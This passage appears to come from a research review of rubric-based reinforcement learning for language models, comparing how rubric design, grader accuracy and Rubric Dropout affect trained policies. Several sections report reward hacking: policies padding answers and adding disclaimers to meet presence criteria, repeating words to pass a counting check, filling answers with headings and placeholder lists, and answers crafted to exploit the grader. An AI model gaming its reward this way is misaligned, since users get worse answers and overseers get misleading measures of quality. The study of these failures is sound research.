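Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B, their more accurate grader. The three panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, they favored the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it on 70% of prompts, and the reverse on 2%.

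In the comparison without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, which was not used in training.

| Quality | Own prompts, untrained | Own prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
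| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on the researchers' own prompts and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, where the judges were more evenly divided. Without the rubric, a majority of judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner in both comparisons.

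Because the panel applied the rubric itself, errors by the training grader can't explain why the two comparisons conflict. Accurate grading still helped. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

The instructions for the judges who worked without the rubric favored short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities. Judges also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. On the correctness scale, an answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, and one with five or more gets a 1. An answer nearly three times as long will therefore tend to lose marks even if the same share of its claims is wrong.

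All three judge models preferred the untrained policy, each on 68% to 73% of prompts, but they may share the same preferences. In effect, they were using a short general rubric that penalized length. The experiment shows that two definitions of quality conflict, but not which one doctors or patients would choose.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria in the 500 rubrics by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

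| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
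| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on the disclaimer criteria, but its safety rating without the rubric fell from 5.76 to 5.61. Graders can easily agree on whether an answer tells the user to consult a doctor, and a policy can add that advice to any answer. Among the factual criteria, the policy improved more on those that require mentioning a topic than on those that require a specific statement, which suggests that broad criteria are easier to satisfy.

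The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. For a given prompt, versions of the answer that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53), made more claims (0.44) and made more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than from being less accurate. No run changed the balance of criteria, so something else in training may have lengthened the answers.

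The HealthBench results are inconclusive. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects on HealthBench consistent with its more balanced criteria, which place 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. But the policy never trained on those criteria, and the judges who rated overall quality never saw them. A simpler explanation is that the answers to HealthBench prompts grew less in length.

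Adding more criteria against errors may not be enough either. After training, slightly more answers met the "no errors" criteria when the panel models graded with the rubric, but the same models rated factual correctness lower when they graded without it. The first result covers only rubrics that include such a criterion. A single yes-or-no verdict may also miss a decline that shows up when judges count wrong claims.

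### Vague criteria and missing criteria

Zhou and colleagues altered medical rubrics in several ways and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version, keeping the grader and the training prompts the same. They added vague and contradictory criteria, written by GPT-4.1, to the original ones. The table shows results from ordinary rubric training, without the hints that their RuscaRL method gives the policy.

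| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| High and low weights swapped | 8.4 | 42.6 |
| Sign of every weight reversed | 4.3 | 38.2 |

The last row separates consistency from validity because only the signs of the weights changed. The grader still decided whether each answer met the same criteria, so its agreement with experts should have been about the same as before. But the policy ended up far worse than the untrained model. It still scored 61.2 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, compared with 62.3 after training on the original rubrics, so it had kept its medical knowledge but learned to write bad answers.

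The middle rows compare the effects of vague criteria and lost coverage. On HealthBench, adding vague criteria reduced the 28.6-point gain by 8.3 points, and removing half the criteria reduced it by 8.8. This test favors the original rubrics, since the policy was trained on other HealthBench prompts with the same kind of criteria. On LLMEval-Med, the losses were 0.9 and 1.7 points out of a gain of 8.5. With the full RuscaRL method, they were 2.9 and 6.7 out of 17.3, though removing criteria also removes some of that method's hints.

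Missing criteria therefore did at least as much harm as vague ones. But the vague criteria were used alongside specific ones, so the experiment doesn't directly show how well a policy learns when only a vague criterion covers some aspect of quality, or whether that is better than having no criterion for it.

### Criteria that contain the answer

A criterion can be specific enough that the grader needs no expertise. In the QUBRIC paper, Zhang and colleagues contrast two criteria for grading an explanation of why water expands when it freezes. One requires the answer to mention hydrogen bonding, so the grader only has to look for it. The other requires a scientifically accurate explanation, which leaves the grader to decide what is accurate.

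All four judges had higher agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 on criteria that contain the necessary facts than on those that rely on the grader's knowledge, with average kappas of 0.72 and 0.61. But the first group had 5,327 verdicts and the second only 59, and nearly all the answers failed the criteria in the second group, which by itself tends to lower kappa. The researchers didn't train separate policies on the two kinds of criteria, so the result concerns agreement only.

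Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, take specificity further and let a program check criteria where possible. Their method, RLR³, trains models that answer questions about images. For a checkable criterion, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that value instead of the policy's. A language model judges the remaining criteria. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to test the grader.

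The researchers tested whether the program check made the grader harder to fool, using 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The grader was about as accurate on ordinary answers without the check (95.3%) as with it (95.0%). Removing the check raised the rate of undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers written to exploit the grader. These differences are modest, and no training run left out the check.

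RLR³ also provides some evidence that broader criteria help. The researchers compared it with training that checked only the final answer, which is about as consistent as a reward can be. Across three sets of training data, RLR³ raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The untrained model scored 73.5. The broader reward trained a slightly better policy each time, even though it included verdicts from a fallible judge. RLR³ also combines scores differently, so the extra criteria may not account for the whole improvement. The researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint from each run.

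A program can also check the wrong thing perfectly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times. An answer that just repeats "delicious" passes a check that only counts the word.

### Specific criteria that fit only one answer

Criteria can be so specific that they describe one good answer and penalize others. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a web form for editing a profile, and the rubric requires an error-message function with a particular name. Any grader could check for that name, but a good programmer might well have chosen another.

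A policy trained on such rubrics scored 68.6 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, below the 71.0 of its starting model. One trained on QUBRIC's rewritten questions and rubrics scored 76.5. These scores came from an earlier evaluator, so they aren't comparable with those from the QUBRIC runs that swapped graders. During training on the original questions, the reward rose on training prompts but declined on held-out ones. The answers grew 56% longer and used about twice as much hedging language.

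The researchers classified the criteria from 50 training examples with original questions and 50 with rewritten ones. Checks for specific facts made up 67% of the criteria for the original questions and 38% for the rewritten ones, while criteria about reasoning steps rose from 6% to 25%. Because the questions changed along with the rubrics, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the criteria. It does show that making criteria easy to check doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

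Carelessly narrowing the question produced criteria that were even easier to grade but gave the policy nothing to learn from. A request for slides introducing automated software testing became a question about the exact definition in version 4.0 of an industry glossary. One resulting criterion required the policy to say it had no access to the glossary. The policy tried to help instead in all four sampled answers, so they all failed. In three such cases, none of the 16 criteria distinguished between the policy's answers, whereas 22 of 29 did after QUBRIC's rewriting. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportions may not be typical.

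### General criteria and criteria for one prompt

Most of the criteria discussed so far apply to a single prompt. Others, such as "uses clear language", can apply to any prompt and are usually broader. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds in training a shopping assistant, which they tested on 200 conversations.

| Reward | Average helpfulness | Repeats a product | Invents a product identifier |
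|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks only | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| General criteria | 60.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Prompt-specific criteria | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
| Prompt-specific plus five general criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

Prompt-specific criteria made the assistant much more helpful than general ones did. But they also led it to recommend the same product twice and to make up identifiers, because nobody had written a criterion against those faults for each conversation. Five general criteria aimed at such faults removed most of them but lowered helpfulness by about one point. The best combination used prompt-specific criteria for the content and general ones for mistakes that could occur in any conversation.

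General criteria are also easier to exploit. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, point out that a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening with a neat bulleted summary. This shortcut earns reward across the training set, whereas a trick that works for one medical fact helps on only a few prompts. Late in their ordinary science run, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

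### Rubrics that change during training

Rubric Dropout makes such shortcuts less dependable by hiding some of the criteria at each step, which can change which answer ranks higher. In the bicarbonate example, answer B scores 0.73 on the full rubric and D scores 0.67. With the calculation criterion hidden, B scores 0.60 and D scores 1.00. With the criterion about explaining the dose hidden instead, B scores 1.00 and D scores 0.55.

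Yang and colleagues explain with a short calculation why this variation could be useful. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict, and let $w_k$ be the weight. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being hidden, the answer's lead over its group, $u$, has the following mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

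Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If half the criteria are hidden at random, both have an average lead of 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first answer and 1.1 for the second. Dropout therefore adds more noise to answers whose lead depends on one criterion than to answers that are better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

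Late in training, dropout helped most on criteria that require real content. At the end of the 8-billion-parameter science run, the policy trained without dropout met 41.9% of criteria about comparisons, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the policy trained with half the criteria hidden met 55.9%. For criteria that ask for examples, dropout raised the pass rate only from 59.5% to 63.4%. In medicine, it raised the pass rate for attention to the patient's context from 31.3% to 44.0% but barely changed the rate for communication. These figures come from a single checkpoint, and the pattern was less regular for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

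Hiding too many criteria removes the benefit. In medicine, hiding 60% of them made the score late in training half a point lower than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

The effect of hiding criteria depends on whether the same ones stay hidden. In the RuscaRL experiment, permanently removing half of the criteria lowered the HealthBench score by 8.8 points. Dropout hides a different half at each step, so the policy still learns from all of them over time. The two experiments used different graders and policies, but together they suggest that a reward can vary a good deal between steps as long as it covers all the criteria over time.

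Near-duplicate criteria make hiding criteria less effective, because one copy can still reward a shortcut while the other is hidden. If each of two copies has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. This version improved Claude's scores further in both fields and at every policy size. A developer who selects criteria for agreement with one another would also favor duplicates.

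Dropout can't add missing criteria to a rubric. Online rubric elicitation, which MohammadHossein Rezaei and others proposed in 2025, tries to add them by comparing pairs of answers during training. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose team includes Rezaei, cite the argument that a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. They suggest online updates and targeted criteria against known faults as next steps for their work. Updating the rubric can also change the reward that the same answer receives later in training. This makes the reward less repeatable, but could improve it if the new criterion detects a real fault.

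### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

In an experiment by Meta's researchers, rubrics made the outcome completely uniform but always favored the wrong text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the researchers removed sections from published computer-science papers and had language models write replacements of similar length. Judges without a rubric preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models involved. With criteria that GPT-5.6 wrote for each task, the replacement scored higher in 100% of comparisons. According to Meta, the criteria rewarded breadth and smooth prose and penalized deliberate omissions.

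The proposed remedy, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), revises the instructions for writing rubrics until expert passages score higher than model-written ones. It then trains a policy on the new rubrics and repeats the process with the improved policy's writing. In a preliminary test with 52 sections from 13 papers, seven rounds of revision moved the average gap on held-out papers from 4.2 points in the model's favor to 2.76 points in the expert's favor.

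The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the grader and GPT-5.6 as the evaluator. The trained policy scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics, on a scale where human writing scores 10. The same approach raised scores from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles. Meta attributes the Wikipedia result partly to the limits of the training grader.

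People also preferred the trained policy to the untrained one, by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. Those are only 38 judgments, and in 18 of them the researchers rated sections of their own papers. Because the comparison was with the untrained model, it doesn't show how much the revised rubrics added over ordinary ones. Novaknown gives no figures for how consistently the grader applied either kind of rubric, so it is unclear whether the improvement came with lower agreement.
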